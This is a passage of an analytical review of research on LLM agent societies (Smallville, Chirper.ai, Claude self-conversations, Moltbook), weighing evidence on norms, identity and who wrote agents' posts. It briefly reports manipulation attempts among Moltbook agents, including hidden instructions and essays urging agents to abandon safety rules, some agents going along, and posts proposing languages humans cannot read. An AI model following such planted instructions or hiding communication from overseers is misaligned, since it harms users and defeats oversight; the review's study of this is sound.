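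After the last round, the better-scoring half of the agents survives to play with newcomers, who receive strategies from the earlier generation. The recipient in the final round has an advantage because it can keep a gift without having to give again. Agents therefore play each game twice, so that each is the final recipient once. Otherwise, some agents would survive because of luck rather than a good strategy.

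The design supplies the goal (to finish with as many units as possible), the threat of elimination and the inheritance of strategies. If generosity lasts for many generations under these rules, this may be because the experimenters kept removing whatever scored badly. In that case, the agents wouldn't need to have the expectations of one another that a norm in Bicchieri's sense requires.

### Why a believable society is weak evidence

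The most careful measurement in Smallville was of how believable the agents were. Park and colleagues had 100 people watch replays of an agent's life and rank five sets of interview answers written for it. The complete agent's answers ranked highest. Removing reflection lowered the rating, and removing planning as well lowered it further. Answers that crowdworkers wrote in character ranked below all of these, at about the same level as those from an agent with no memory.

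The experiment shows that written personas, memory and reflection produce consistent characters, but it can't show that the characters invented anything. A good novelist's villagers are believable too, because one person wrote them all. In a simulation, the model's training text is a second source of material. Yuriko described her neighbour Adam Smith as an economist who had written *The Wealth of Nations*. The model can also use its training text to fill in what villagers do on Valentine's Day.

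Reflection is a particular problem for research on identity. Regularly prompting an agent for "high-level insights" about itself and its relationships will produce statements about who it is and where it belongs. If the group later shares such statements, the researcher has to work out how many came from the prompt.

Rerunning a simulation with one element changed, such as the personas, the goals or the agents' access to one another's messages, would show whether a norm depends on that element. But such runs are expensive. Ren and colleagues ran five simulations, all with the same set-up, and each took about a week and cost more than $500.

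### A year on Chirper.ai

Chirper.ai is a social network much like X, except that every account is an agent. According to *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (2026), people create each agent with a short description of its identity, interests and personality, and the platform runs the agents on a pool of different models. The agents have a memory and repeatedly choose from a menu of actions such as posting, replying, searching and following.

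He, Wallis and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence chatbots mimic human collective behaviour*, asked whether such agents show homophily, people's tendency to associate with others like themselves. Communities formed around a common language among 33,299 agents, and around similar content among the 17,746 that mostly used English. The result about language is unsurprising, since an agent that writes in Japanese will mostly find and answer posts in Japanese even if it has no preference for similar agents. Hashemi and Macy (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, dispute the result about content. They argue that the measure used, based on likes, dislikes and comments from Chirper.ai's first 24 days, is biased towards finding homophily.

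Researchers examined who followed whom in data on 32,000 agents and 7 million English posts from April 2023 to May 2024. Agents' posts were 1.22 times as similar to posts from their own community as to posts from random outsiders. Agents were also 1.91 times as likely to follow a similar agent as a random one, judged by their posts at the time, so the similarity came before the link. This doesn't prove that agents prefer similar company, because they find one another by searching for words and browsing trending topics, and an agent with a persona about cats will come across other cat accounts first.

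Social influence is harder to show. Agents' posts drifted over time from the descriptions their creators wrote, and agents connected by a follow became more alike, with similarity rising about sixfold over a year. The same convergence occurred among 4,805 agents that had no description, so written personas can't be the whole cause. But Hashemi and Macy also found that AI-text detection software recognised the posts more easily over time. They suggest that agents reinforced one another's style. A shift towards one style across the whole population, for instance because the platform changed its models, would also have made connected agents more alike, even if they never read each other's posts. Comparing connected agents with unconnected ones over the same months would help separate these explanations. Hashemi and Macy call their work descriptive rather than causal.

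Their attempt to predict agents' opinions gives some idea of how much the personas contributed. A classifier given only an agent's description predicted whether the agent was for or against humans with an F1 score (a standard measure of accuracy) of 80 out of 100. Adding the posts and opinions of the agent's neighbours in the network raised the score to 83. For political leaning, the score rose from 64 to 69. Some of these small gains must come from agents choosing similar neighbours in the first place.

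Humans were the seventh most popular topic on Chirper.ai, with hashtags such as #KillAllHumans and #SaveHumanity. These and #AIRights were among the topics with little connection to the agents' descriptions, which makes them the site's best candidates for a collective self-narrative. However, "AI" was one of the five most common themes in the descriptions, and models are trained on plenty of fiction about machines turning on people. Posts about humans contained more anger and disgust than the average post but also more optimism.

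Agents' opinions of humans looked polarised, with most near one extreme or the other. However, Hashemi and Macy scored each agent by averaging its posts about humans, each rated −1, 0 or +1, so an agent that posted only once could only score one of those three values. They also identified 1,678 liberal and 310 conservative agents. These scored 0.78 on a polarisation index, compared with 0.33 to 0.42 in human networks, but the researchers had left out agents with weak leanings. The agents only slightly favoured following their own side, scoring 0.13 on a scale from 0 (following others regardless of politics) to 1 (following only their own side), while people score 0.58.

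Toxic language was common but similarly scattered. About 31% of agents published at least one post that Google's Perspective tool rated as toxic, and these agents followed one another less selectively than toxic users do in human networks. For 80% of these agents, toxic posts attracted slightly less engagement than their other posts. This might reflect mild disapproval, but the engagement measure combines likes, views and comments, so a toxic post that drew many rebukes would still register high engagement.

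### Two copies of a model with nothing to do

In 2025, Anthropic connected pairs of Claude Opus 4 instances without giving them a persona, setting or task, using prompts such as "You have complete freedom." Anthropic reported in the model's system card, the report that a developer publishes with a new model, that the instances soon began to discuss consciousness and their own existence in 90 to 100% of the conversations. Then they thanked each other profusely. By 30 turns, most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emoji or blank messages. The word "consciousness" appeared about 96 times in the average transcript, and one transcript contained 2,725 spiral emoji. In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, a researcher who ran such experiments recalls that the conversations differed in flavour and exact end point but basically all followed this course.

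Anthropic calls the end state the "spiritual bliss" attractor. An attractor is a state that a process tends to reach from many starting points. Anthropic had not trained the model to behave this way.

Both parts of the pattern, the claims about experience and the religious language, are shared priors, since a model can produce either without talking to a second copy of itself. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) describes single GPT, Claude and Gemini models that gave similar first-person reports of experience when a prompt kept directing them to attend to their own processing. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) describes conversations in which a human interviewer's prompts helped steer Claude into the vocabulary of Buddhism, Gnosticism and other traditions, until it called itself "Claude-Maitreya".

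The second copy may amplify the first one's behavior. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) describes a proposed explanation in which each model reflects its partner's positive tendencies back in a slightly stronger form. If every reply were 5% more effusive than the message before it, the sixtieth message would be almost 18 times as effusive as the first. A person would normally interrupt this by changing the subject or asking for something. Giving the model a task is less reliable protection, since the model had a role or a job in Anthropic's automated safety tests and still reached the same state within 50 turns in about 13% of them.

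Another possible explanation is that the model likes the state and steers towards it. When Anthropic showed Claude Opus 4 the transcripts, it described them as joyous and endorsed continuing such conversations. But when instances could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, usually with warm thanks and before any of the spiritual material, which would be odd if the model were trying to reach that state.

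Self-conversations between later Claude models are less often about consciousness and less likely to end in spiritual bliss. For the 2026 system card of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran 200 self-conversations of 30 turns with each of several models. Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations and in fewer than 5% of Claude Opus 4.6's and Mythos Preview's. Of Claude Opus 4.1's conversations, 32% ended in spiritual bliss, while none did for models from the 4.5 generation onwards. Opus 4.6's conversations most often ended with exchanges of single emoji (57%), and 55% of Mythos Preview's ended in coherent but circular talk about being unable to stop. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, has a chapter on model welfare but no section on self-conversations.

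*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) reports a different result for the 4.5 generation. The researchers ran five conversations of 60 messages with each of seven models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B regularly reached the bliss state, while Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly didn't.

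The conflict may come partly from different definitions. Lopez-Sola and colleagues had a model sort conversations into six phases and counted the last two as bliss. One of those two is "symbolic compression", which might well include exchanges of bare emoji, whereas Anthropic put emoji exchanges in a separate category. The two teams also used different opening prompts. Either way, the drift isn't unique to one company's training. Lopez-Sola and colleagues go further and attribute it to the dynamics of dialogue itself rather than to particular models, but that is hard to reconcile with three of the seven models not showing it.

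They also tested whether a finished conversation affects what a model does next, by leaving the transcript in its context and giving it questionnaires and harmful requests. The models became more likely to call nature conscious and less likely to favour mechanistic explanations. Most also responded safely to the harmful requests more often. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, a conversation about arithmetic had a similar effect on safety, so the spiritual content may have contributed little to that effect.

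Influence is hard to distinguish from shared habits when a model talks to a copy of itself. Ko and Geiping therefore also paired different models, in 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. They converted each reply into a vector representing its content and style, and compared where the debates ended. When a model debated a copy of itself, its final replies fell in a distinct region, even when both copies had neutral roles instead of opposing sides. Different models moved towards each other's regions, but by unequal amounts. GPT-4.1 nano shifted easily. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed little and drew its partners towards its own style, including its habit of commenting on the conversation. Anthropic found the same habit when Haiku talked to itself, with the conversation as the main topic half the time. Shared habits can't explain why a different model starts doing this after being paired with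 Haiku.

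## Moltbook and the problem of telling agents' posts from people's

Researchers who connect two models know that no person wrote the replies. Nobody could be sure of that for posts on Moltbook, a public forum for agents, and the site's most famous posts have the most doubtful authorship.

### How the forum works

Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook on 28 January 2026 and said that an AI assistant had written all of its code. The site works much like Reddit. Agents post in topic communities called submolts, and they can comment, vote and follow one another. The rules allow people only to read.

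According to *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), an agent registers on Moltbook with a single request, and its owner then confirms by email and with a post on X. Moltbook's instructions tell the agent to add the site to its heartbeat, after which it regularly downloads a checklist from Moltbook's server and works through it. This may mean reading the feed, commenting or posting. Moltbook can therefore change what thousands of agents do by editing one file. Around 1 March, it rewrote the checklist to tell agents not to post "just because it's been a while", and the number of posts per day fell by 48%.

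In its first weeks, Moltbook reported more than 1.5 million registered agents. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, found only 184,909 agents that posted or commented before 6 October. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million, an average of 88 agents each. Yet Zerhoudi and colleagues examined 106,916 X accounts linked to agents and found that nearly all had just one agent. Both findings could be right, because scripts could register agents in bulk and most registered agents never posted. But someone with several X accounts would be counted as several owners, and 71% of the linked accounts had a default picture and no biography.

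### The exposed database and the puzzle

On 31 January, the news site 404 Media reported that Moltbook's database was unprotected, which let anyone take over any agent and post in its name. Moltbook went offline, fixed the fault and reset every agent's access key. Any post from the first days may therefore have come from someone other than the account's owner or the owner's agent. The fix did not block a simpler way for people to post. Reece Rogers, a reporter for *Wired*, posted on the site by copying the commands that agents use.

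In February, Moltbook introduced a check meant to keep people out. Before a post appears, its sender must quickly solve a maths puzzle about lobsters, written in garbled text that a language model can read faster than a person. Solving it shows that the sender has access to a model, but a person can have a model solve the puzzle and then post their own words. In the week after the puzzle became part of agents' instructions on 25 February, the share of posts with verified status fell from 60% to 28%, and the share flagged as spam rose from 8% to 16%. Moltbook also relaxed its rules on following at that time, so the puzzle may not have caused the increase in spam.

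Meta bought Moltbook on 10 March and moved its team into Meta Superintelligence Labs. By then the site had passed its peak. About 124,000 agents were active per week around the launch, but De Marzo and colleagues found that this number later fell by more than 90%. In early October, the site still received about 10,000 posts a day, but only a few tens of new agents became active daily. It was still running late in the year. Meta also wants billions of agents from its own assistant, Muse, to work together, according to *Zuckerberg Wants To Build A Giant Online Network Of AI Agents* (Yildirim, 2026).

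### The posts that made Moltbook famous

On 29 January, a post announced that the Church of Molt was open and that 63 seats for prophets remained. Its followers called themselves Crustafarians. Other posts discussed whether agents were conscious or declared humanity obsolete. Some proposed languages that people couldn't read, including a widely shared post in which an agent encouraged others to create an encrypted language. Elon Musk called the site "the very early stages of the singularity".

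Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, found that several of the most popular screenshots either came from people's marketing accounts or showed posts that didn't exist on Moltbook. *The Verge* linked several prominent accounts to people with something to promote. The evidence about who wrote most of the other posts is indirect.

### Li's timing method

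Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to infer authorship from timing. An agent that wakes on a schedule should post at fairly even intervals, whereas a person who tells it to post immediately breaks the rhythm. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation (CoV) of the gaps between an account's posts:

CoV = standard deviation of the gaps ÷ mean gap

The standard deviation measures how far the gaps between posts typically are from their mean. Dividing it by the mean makes it possible to compare an agent that posts every half hour with one that posts once a day.

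Suppose two accounts, Tern and Wren, each post five times in 16 hours. Tern runs on a schedule. Wren's owner has it post at 8:00, 8:30 and 9:00 p.m., goes to bed, and has it post again at 11:30 a.m. and noon the next day.

| Account | Gaps in hours | Mean | Standard deviation | CoV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tern | 3.8, 4.2, 3.8, 4.2 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Wren | 0.5, 0.5, 14.5, 0.5 | 4 | 6.1 | 1.5 |

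Li left out comments, since agents can reply as soon as another agent mentions them, and ignored gaps of less than a second as duplicates. The method requires at least five posts, which only 9,838 of the 55,932 accounts in the first two weeks had:

| CoV | Li's class | Share of classified accounts |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.3 | very regular | 5.9% |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | regular | 9.4% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | mixed | 29.9% |
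| 1.0 to 2.0 | irregular | 37.8% |
| above 2.0 | very irregular | 16.9% |

Li classifies accounts below 0.5 as autonomous (15.3%) and those above 1.0 as human-influenced (54.8%). The first version of the paper, dated five days earlier, gave 26.5% and 36.8%. It covered fewer days and included accounts with as few as three posts.

### The supporting evidence

In the first version, other signs of human control were more common where posting times were irregular. Owners with no followers on X, which may indicate throwaway accounts, made up 18% of the very regular class and 29% of the very irregular one. A score for promotional or scripted-sounding text was twice as high in the very irregular class. In the revision, which covers more posts and uses simpler text matching, neither the owners' profiles nor the text was significantly related to timing. Li concludes that the signals capture different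 aspects of human involvement, but timing may instead be a poor measure of it.

The revision therefore relies mainly on the outage. Li reports that 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% of accounts overall, and concludes that human-operated agents returned first. But these figures come from the first version and don't match the revision's overall share of 54.8%. The revision also includes the opposite claim, that scheduled agents resumed before people did, with 47.9% of active accounts looking autonomous from 3 to 6 February. Since every agent needed a new key, an agent's early return may only show that its owner was paying attention. Li prepared the paper in under three weeks with extensive help from AI tools, and warns that errors may remain.

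### Where the viral themes began

Li used keyword searches to find the first post on each of six themes, then checked when the account behind it posted and whether the theme became rarer after the outage.

| Theme | CoV of the first account | Fall in the theme's share after the outage | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | above 1.0 | 2.5-fold | probably a person |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | above 1.0 | 2.5-fold | probably a person |
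| Crustafarianism | above 1.0 | 2.9-fold | probably a person |
| Hostility to humans | 0.88 | 7.2-fold | probably a person |
| "My human" | unknown | 3.9-fold | Moltbook's instructions |
| Secret languages | unknown | 1.6-fold | unclear |

None of the six began with an account that Li classes as autonomous, but this is not conclusive. Li could classify only four of the first posters, and only 15.3% of classified accounts counted as autonomous, so four accounts drawn at random would have about a 51% chance of including no autonomous ones.

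A fall in a theme's share doesn't show whether people or agents wrote it either. "My human" became rarer by a larger factor than three of the four themes Li attributes to people, yet Li traces the phrase to Moltbook's suggestion that agents share something they had done for "your human". OpenClaw's own template also uses that phrase, so agents could have picked it up before they joined. Themes may also fade because they are no longer new.

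The keywords are also broad. The ones for consciousness include "awareness" and "existence", and the first match was a post about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. Li thinks such sophisticated content suggests careful human writing, but language models easily produce posts like that.

### Testing the method

An agent can post irregularly even if nobody prompts it. A heartbeat determines when it checks Moltbook, but it may then decide not to post. If it posts at random after a fraction q of its checks, the CoV of the gaps between its posts is √(1 − q). The CoV falls below 0.5 only if the agent posts after more than three quarters of its checks. An agent that posts after one check in ten has a CoV of 0.95, so Li's method would classify it as mixed even if its owner never intervened.

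A single interruption can push the score above 1. Suppose an agent posts exactly every four hours for ten days, apart from one gap of 44 hours, the length Li gives for the outage. Its 49 gaps of four hours and one of 44 have a mean of 4.8 hours and a standard deviation of 5.6, so its CoV is 1.17, which counts as human-influenced. But the start and end times Li gives for the outage are about 68 hours apart, and a gap of that length would raise the score to 1.7. The method as Li describes it doesn't remove the outage from the calculation.

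If Li left the outage gap in, the evidence from the restart is partly circular. Any account that posted before the outage and soon after it has one very long gap between posts, so it would tend to look irregular even if it otherwise ran on a perfect schedule.

Zerhoudi and colleagues found that Moltbook also changed its instructions during Li's two weeks, on 5 February, from a check every four hours to one every 30 minutes. An agent that followed the instructions would have changed its rhythm without any prompting. They also found that, of the 100 most active accounts that were still active in March, 99 had a CoV above 0.7, although their typical gaps of under four minutes pointed to automation. These scores include comments, so they aren't directly comparable with Li's, but they show that software can be very irregular.

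The opposite error is to mistake a person's scheduled posts for an agent's. An owner can write posts in advance and have a script send one every four hours, which gives a CoV close to zero. Li acknowledges this possibility but thinks people would find a regular schedule inconvenient to maintain, although a script would maintain it for them. One group of posts in which most authors looked autonomous was about "CLAW Mint", and Zerhoudi and colleagues describe large numbers of automated posts on Moltbook that create units of a cryptocurrency called "claw". Some of Li's most regular accounts may therefore be scripts that people set up to collect tokens, rather than agents run by a model.

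The third case is an owner who writes a persona file once and leaves. If the file tells an agent to be the prophet of a lobster religion, the agent may post about it at regular intervals for weeks. A reader could correctly infer from the timing that nobody is prompting the agent, but the religion was still the owner's idea. Conversely, an owner who types "have a look at Moltbook" whenever they remember will make the timing irregular without adding anything to the content of the posts.

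### Degrees of human authorship

These cases suggest that asking whether a person or an agent wrote a post is too simple.

| What the owner does | What the model contributes | What the timing may look like |
|---|---|---|
| Posts through the agent's account | nothing | irregular, or regular with a timer |
| Dictates a post to the agent | nothing, or small changes | irregular, or regular with a timer |
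| Tells it to post about a theme | the wording and arguments | usually irregular |
| Tells it to visit Moltbook | the theme and wording | usually irregular |
| Writes a persona and leaves | the posts, within that persona | depends on the schedule and how often it posts |
| Leaves the default files unchanged | the posts, shaped by its training and by the developers' and Moltbook's instructions | depends on the schedule and how often it posts |

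Li's method can at best show when an owner intervened. It can't distinguish an owner dictating a post, which makes the post worthless as evidence about agents, from an owner prompting the agent to visit the site, which hardly matters. Li's findings are a good reason not to treat the viral posts as spontaneous, but 54.8% is not a reliable estimate of the share of accounts that people were controlling. Li suggests testing the method on agents whose prompting is already known to the researchers.

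### Prompted agents can still influence one another

Even if a person dictated the founding post of the Church of Molt, other agents may have read it and added to the religion without prompting. That would still be a collective self-narrative, though one that a person started. Laboratory researchers likewise add committed agents to a group, and those agents cause real changes in the others.

De Marzo and colleagues argue that more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments in eight months are too many for people to have directed each interaction. They think the resulting patterns reflect agents' tendency to follow majorities and popular content. The volume rules out people typing everything by hand, but it doesn't show that agents were reading one another. Li found that four accounts produced 32% of the comments collected in the first ten days, almost all on 5 February. When two of them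 commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart, which suggests a script. De Marzo and colleagues excluded about 10 million comments on posts flooded by spam bots, roughly half of the comments they had stored.

Li thinks agents' replies quickly dilute a person's influence. In threads started by human-influenced accounts, the first post averaged 119 words, direct replies 65, and replies to those replies 16. In threads started by autonomous accounts, the averages were 67, 68 and 38. But length is a poor measure of influence. For example, an agent could join the Church of Molt with a reply of only a few words, and the founding post would still have influenced it.

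## What the Moltbook data show about norms, identity and mutual influence

Several research teams searched Moltbook's early posts for signs of a society, and their conclusions seem to contradict one another. One team reports that most communities had norms and that agents defended them. Another found no norm enforcement, and a third found that commenting on another agent's post didn't change what an agent wrote afterwards. Nearly all the teams treated the posts as written by agents, so the doubts about who wrote them apply to all their figures.

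### Recurring patterns within communities

For *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) merged ten public datasets into a record of 148,335 agents, 1.04 million posts and 3.16 million comments from 27 January to 28 February. To look for norms, they took the 189 submolts with at least 100 posts and converted each post into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. They used an algorithm to group each submolt's posts into clusters, then had a language model classify whether the ten posts nearest each cluster's centre showed a clear norm. The model classified 406 of the 861 clusters as showing one, and 130 of the 189 submolts (69%) had at least one such cluster.

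A "norm" in this test is a recurring kind of post, which could be a custom in Bicchieri's sense or the output of a script. Ten posts from the centre of a cluster are also bound to resemble one another, because the algorithm groups similar posts. The judge might have assessed clusters drawn from a random mix of posts across the site just as favourably. Feng and colleagues report no such comparison, so their result doesn't show that the patterns were specific to communities.

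They did check the judge against mbc-20, a system for creating and trading tokens in which every transaction is a post with a standard block of code. The judge mentioned tokens in its descriptions of almost exactly the clusters made up of these posts. This shows that the judge can recognise near-identical posts, which is much easier than recognising a shared way of arguing or greeting. Some of the 406 "norms" are therefore token transactions. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) reports that one operation posted the same transaction 2,411 times under 136 agent names.

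Other studies disagree about whether communities kept to their subject. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that 66% of posts in m/crypto were about tokens and markets, and that 73% of those in m/philosophy were about identity or consciousness. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that cryptocurrency made up only 23% of m/crypto and that the most common topic in m/philosophy was AI and technology. Of the 863 communities they tested, 92.5% contained a broad mix of topics, and m/chess had posts on many subjects but none on chess.

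This conflict arises partly because the studies categorize posts differently. A post about machine consciousness counts as "identity" in a scheme with six themes, but may count as "AI" in one with 13 topics. The data of Li, Ma and colleagues also end on 4 February, more than a month before those of Zerhoudi and colleagues. Embeddings mainly capture what a text is about, so they are poorly suited to detecting a style that a community might share across different subjects.

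### Warnings, complaints and downvotes

Manik and Wang (*OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, 2026) asked whether agents object when another agent posts risky instructions. They used 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments by 14,490 agents from the Moltbook Observatory Archive, a public record of the site. They classed a post as an instruction if it contained any term from a list that included "run", "should" and "how to", and 7,173 posts (18.4%) did. They classed a comment as norm enforcement if it contained a warning such as "unsafe", "risky" or "don't do this".

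Comments on posts containing instructions were more likely to be warnings than comments on other posts. Manik and Wang chart this difference but don't state the rates, and they call it significant without describing a statistical test. Overall, most comments fit none of their categories, and approving comments outnumbered warnings.

Keyword matching can also misclassify agreement as norm enforcement. Suppose one agent posts, "You should read any add-on before you run it," and another replies, "Agreed, unsigned add-ons are risky." The post counts as an instruction and the reply as norm enforcement, although the reply corrects nobody. Security advice will often produce such pairs, and that alone could explain the difference. Even genuine warnings are ambiguous evidence of an emergent norm, since the caution may come from training.

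Zhang and colleagues measured how agents responded to manipulation, using a larger extract from the same archive, with 27,269 agents, 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments from 28 January to 5 February. Their software flagged 15,915 attempts to hijack or manipulate other agents, such as hidden instructions or essays urging agents to break free of their safety rules. Of the responses, 7.5% were warnings or reports, 4.9% went along with the attempt, and 17% discussed it as philosophy. Zhang and colleagues see the philosophical discussion as a weakness because those agents treated an attack as an interesting topic. But a reply that argues against an essay on liberation may also be an objection, so the 7.5% figure could understate how often agents objected.

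The strongest evidence that agents defended their communities comes from their complaints about token posts, which made up 57.2% of all posts in MoltNet. On 9 February alone, 356,389 of them appeared. Feng and colleagues collected 886 posts that discussed mbc-20 in ordinary language from 160 submolts unrelated to tokens, and classified 305 of them as complaints. One was "every other post is mbc-20 mint spam — zero actual conversations". Complaints appeared in 21 of the 30 submolts that had received token posts and discussed them, and in 30 of the 60 that had discussed them without receiving any.

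These complaints look more like norm enforcement than the recurring patterns do, because they express disapproval of other accounts' behavior. But there was only about one complaint for every 2,000 token posts. Feng and colleagues counted posts but not comments, so they may have missed rebukes addressed directly to the offenders. The complaints also don't show why the agents objected. Token posts crowd out other posts in a feed, so any agent reading it has a reason to complain, even if it expects no support from other agents.

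Zerhoudi and colleagues, by contrast, found no evidence that agents enforced community norms. They counted 3.16 million upvotes but only 19,340 downvotes on 1.3 million posts, and only 1,084 downvotes on 6.7 million comments. A classifier trained on human debates labeled 0.01% of the relations between messages as disagreement. A few hundred complaints among a million posts would barely change these numbers, so the two studies don't contradict each other on this point.

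The classifier probably missed a lot of disagreement, though. Feng and colleagues used a language model to label comments that were openly hostile to another agent, and it found hostility in 3.6% of comments even under posts that were not hostile. Open hostility should be rarer than disagreement, yet this figure is hundreds of times higher than the classifier's figure for disagreement.

A rule from Moltbook may have done more to reduce cryptocurrency promotion than the complaints did. On 14 February, Moltbook banned such posts in m/general, the default community, and their number there fell by 83%, from 24,055 to 4,167 a day. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that hard limits change agents' behaviour while soft guidance doesn't. However, the week before the ban included the flood of token posts, so the number would probably have fallen anyway. Cryptocurrency's share of posts in m/general fell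 only from 40.5% to 35.7%.

Their other main example is also less clear than it seems. From 8 February, Moltbook limited new agents to three posts and 20 comments in their first 24 hours, and newcomers' average first-day activity fell by 88%. But they still averaged 3.57 posts, above the limit, while their other actions, mostly comments, fell from about 29 to 0.4, far below what the limit allowed. The drop more likely happened because different kinds of accounts were joining, such as scripts that posted tokens and never commented.

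### How much agents wrote about identity

Identity was among the most common subjects in every study that measured it, but its share depends heavily on the method.

| Study | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | posts with keywords for consciousness and agency | 12.9% |
| Zhang and colleagues | posts with terms such as "consciousness" or "autonomy" | 29.2% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | posts and comments closest in meaning to examples about identity, memory or existence | 22.5% |
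| Li, Ma and colleagues | English posts whose titles fell into clusters about consciousness and identity | 30.9% |

The highest figure comes from Li, Ma and colleagues, who had an algorithm sort 106,136 titles into 150 clusters. Two of the researchers looked at each cluster's typical words and a sample of its posts, named it, and then grouped the clusters into six themes. The shares of the six themes add up to 100%, so there was no category for posts that fitted none of them. Some vague titles were probably counted under identity as a result.

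The posts in this theme often discuss the gap between sessions. One agent wrote, "Every morning I wake up with no memories," and said it checked its diary to find out who it was. This closely follows OpenClaw's template, which describes an agent's files as its continuity. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that agents' similar self-descriptions persisted through six changes to Moltbook's instructions, and they attribute this to the underlying models. But those changes did not alter OpenClaw's files, so the template could equally be the cause. In either case, an agent could write such a post without having read another agent's version.

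Zhang and colleagues make a stronger claim, that the society developed in three phases: agents first bonded as a tribe, then built institutions, and after five days had a stable society. Language about group identity appeared in 47 to 67% of the content in the first two days and later fell to 14%, while talk about governance and the economy rose to about a third each. But very few agents were on the site in the first phase. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, counted 19 agents in comment threads on 28 January and 205 on 29 January, compared with 23,262 on 4 February. Most of the agents in the "stable society" therefore missed the earlier phases. The same shift in topics would appear if a few newcomers introduced themselves and thousands of accounts then arrived and posted about tokens.

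The counts of institutions have a similar problem because they rely on keywords. Zhang and colleagues found 99,952 mentions of governance and 19,988 of religion, but mentioning governance doesn't show that agents governed anything. Keywords can also match unrelated posts. The cryptocurrency count covered 55.5% of posts, largely because "molt", the name of a token, is also part of the site's name. Crustafarianism, the best-known product of the supposed society, had 153 posts in its submolt, or 0.1% of the total, and 51 subscribers.

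### Signs of a shared identity

Agents saw themselves as a group. By the second day some were calling one another "moltys", and *Autoreflection* (2026) quotes a post that described the site as "a space FOR agents". Li, Ma and colleagues found that greetings often used the lobster emoji and described a first visit as hatching. They interpret these habits as passwords that separate members from outsiders, and argue that agents enforced this separation.

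They report no measurements of policing, however. Shared identity also requires agents to treat members and outsiders differently, which is hard to study on Moltbook because nearly every account claims to be a member. A researcher would need to find posts from accounts that openly belonged to people or to a rival group of agents, and compare the replies they received.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether agents that wrote more about identity were also more sociable. They ranked agents with at least three posts by how often they used identity language, split them into quarters, and counted how many others each agent interacted with.

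| Use of identity language | Average number of partners |
|---|---|
| lowest quarter | 18.0 |
| second quarter | 31.1 |
| third quarter | 35.4 |
| highest quarter | 22.1 |

They conclude that the agents that discuss consciousness most "interact least". The quarter of agents that used the most identity language did have fewer partners than the two middle quarters, but the quarter that used the least had even fewer. The highest quarter also posted slightly less than the others, which would have given other agents fewer chances to respond.

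Individual identities had little effect on what agents wrote. Feng and colleagues compared posts with their own authors' profile descriptions and with those of randomly chosen agents. Only 5.8% of posts matched their own author's description better than 95% of the random pairs did, when chance alone would give 5%. The figure for comments was 11%. One reason may be that many descriptions were so alike that a post matching one would match thousands of others. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 62% of agents described themselves in terms of AI or technology.

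### Opinions of humans

Zhang and colleagues counted 13,644 posts with pro-human language (9.9%) and 646 with anti-human language (0.47%), a ratio of 21 to 1, despite Moltbook's reputation for hostility to people. About nine posts in ten had neither. A friendly remark about an agent's owner could easily count as pro-human, so the counts are better evidence that hostile language was rare than that agents had a considered view of humanity.

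Zerhoudi and colleagues used a broader category, "manipulative" content, which includes anti-human rhetoric along with flattery, appeals to fear and demands for obedience. This category made up 17.3% of all the posts and comments they labelled and 38.3% of those about identity. These figures don't measure how much of the content was hostile to humans, but they show how easily one could describe the same site as friendly or sinister.

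Votes are an even worse guide to opinion. The highest-scoring post in Zhang and colleagues' data was called "NUCLEAR WAR" and had 730,718 upvotes, about 27 times the number of agents in the dataset. Another post on the site described a flaw in the voting system and included a program that sent 50 votes at once. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' later data, no post had more than 7,858 upvotes, which suggests that Moltbook removed either the inflated scores or the posts.

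The inflated scores matter because Zhang and colleagues also report that attack posts scored six times as high as other posts on average. The four highest-scoring posts were all attack posts and together had 2.77 million upvotes. Those four would account for more than half of the attack posts' total score even if all 15,915 flagged items had been posts.

### How common were grievances?

None of these studies gives a separate share for posts about rights, unpaid work, deletion or ownership. The figures for identity can't be used instead, because an agent can wonder whether it is conscious without objecting to how it is treated. Li, Ma and colleagues also put a cluster of posts about memory loss under code infrastructure instead of identity, because the agents were discussing memory loss as a technical problem.

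Their analysis of tone gives a rough idea of how often posts about identity sounded aggrieved. Software classified 75.4% of these posts as neutral, 13.8% as positive and 10.8% as negative. A second classifier found that the dominant emotion was anger in 2.1%, fear in 2.0%, disgust in 0.5% and sadness in 0.2%. Together, these make up about 5% of posts about identity, or 1.5% of all the English posts.

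The true share of grievances could be higher or lower than 1.5%, because an agent can object to deletion in calm language, and the anger in a post about identity may be directed at spammers. A proper count would need people or a model to read a random sample of posts and record any views on how agents are treated, including favourable ones.

### Does commenting on a post change what an agent writes?

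Li, Li and Zhou made the most direct attempt to measure mutual influence. They used 290,251 posts and 1.84 million comments from the launch to 8 February, after removing posts that accounts had repeated more than 1,000 times. They define socialization as a change in an agent's observable behaviour caused by sustained interaction, beyond any drift that would have happened anyway.

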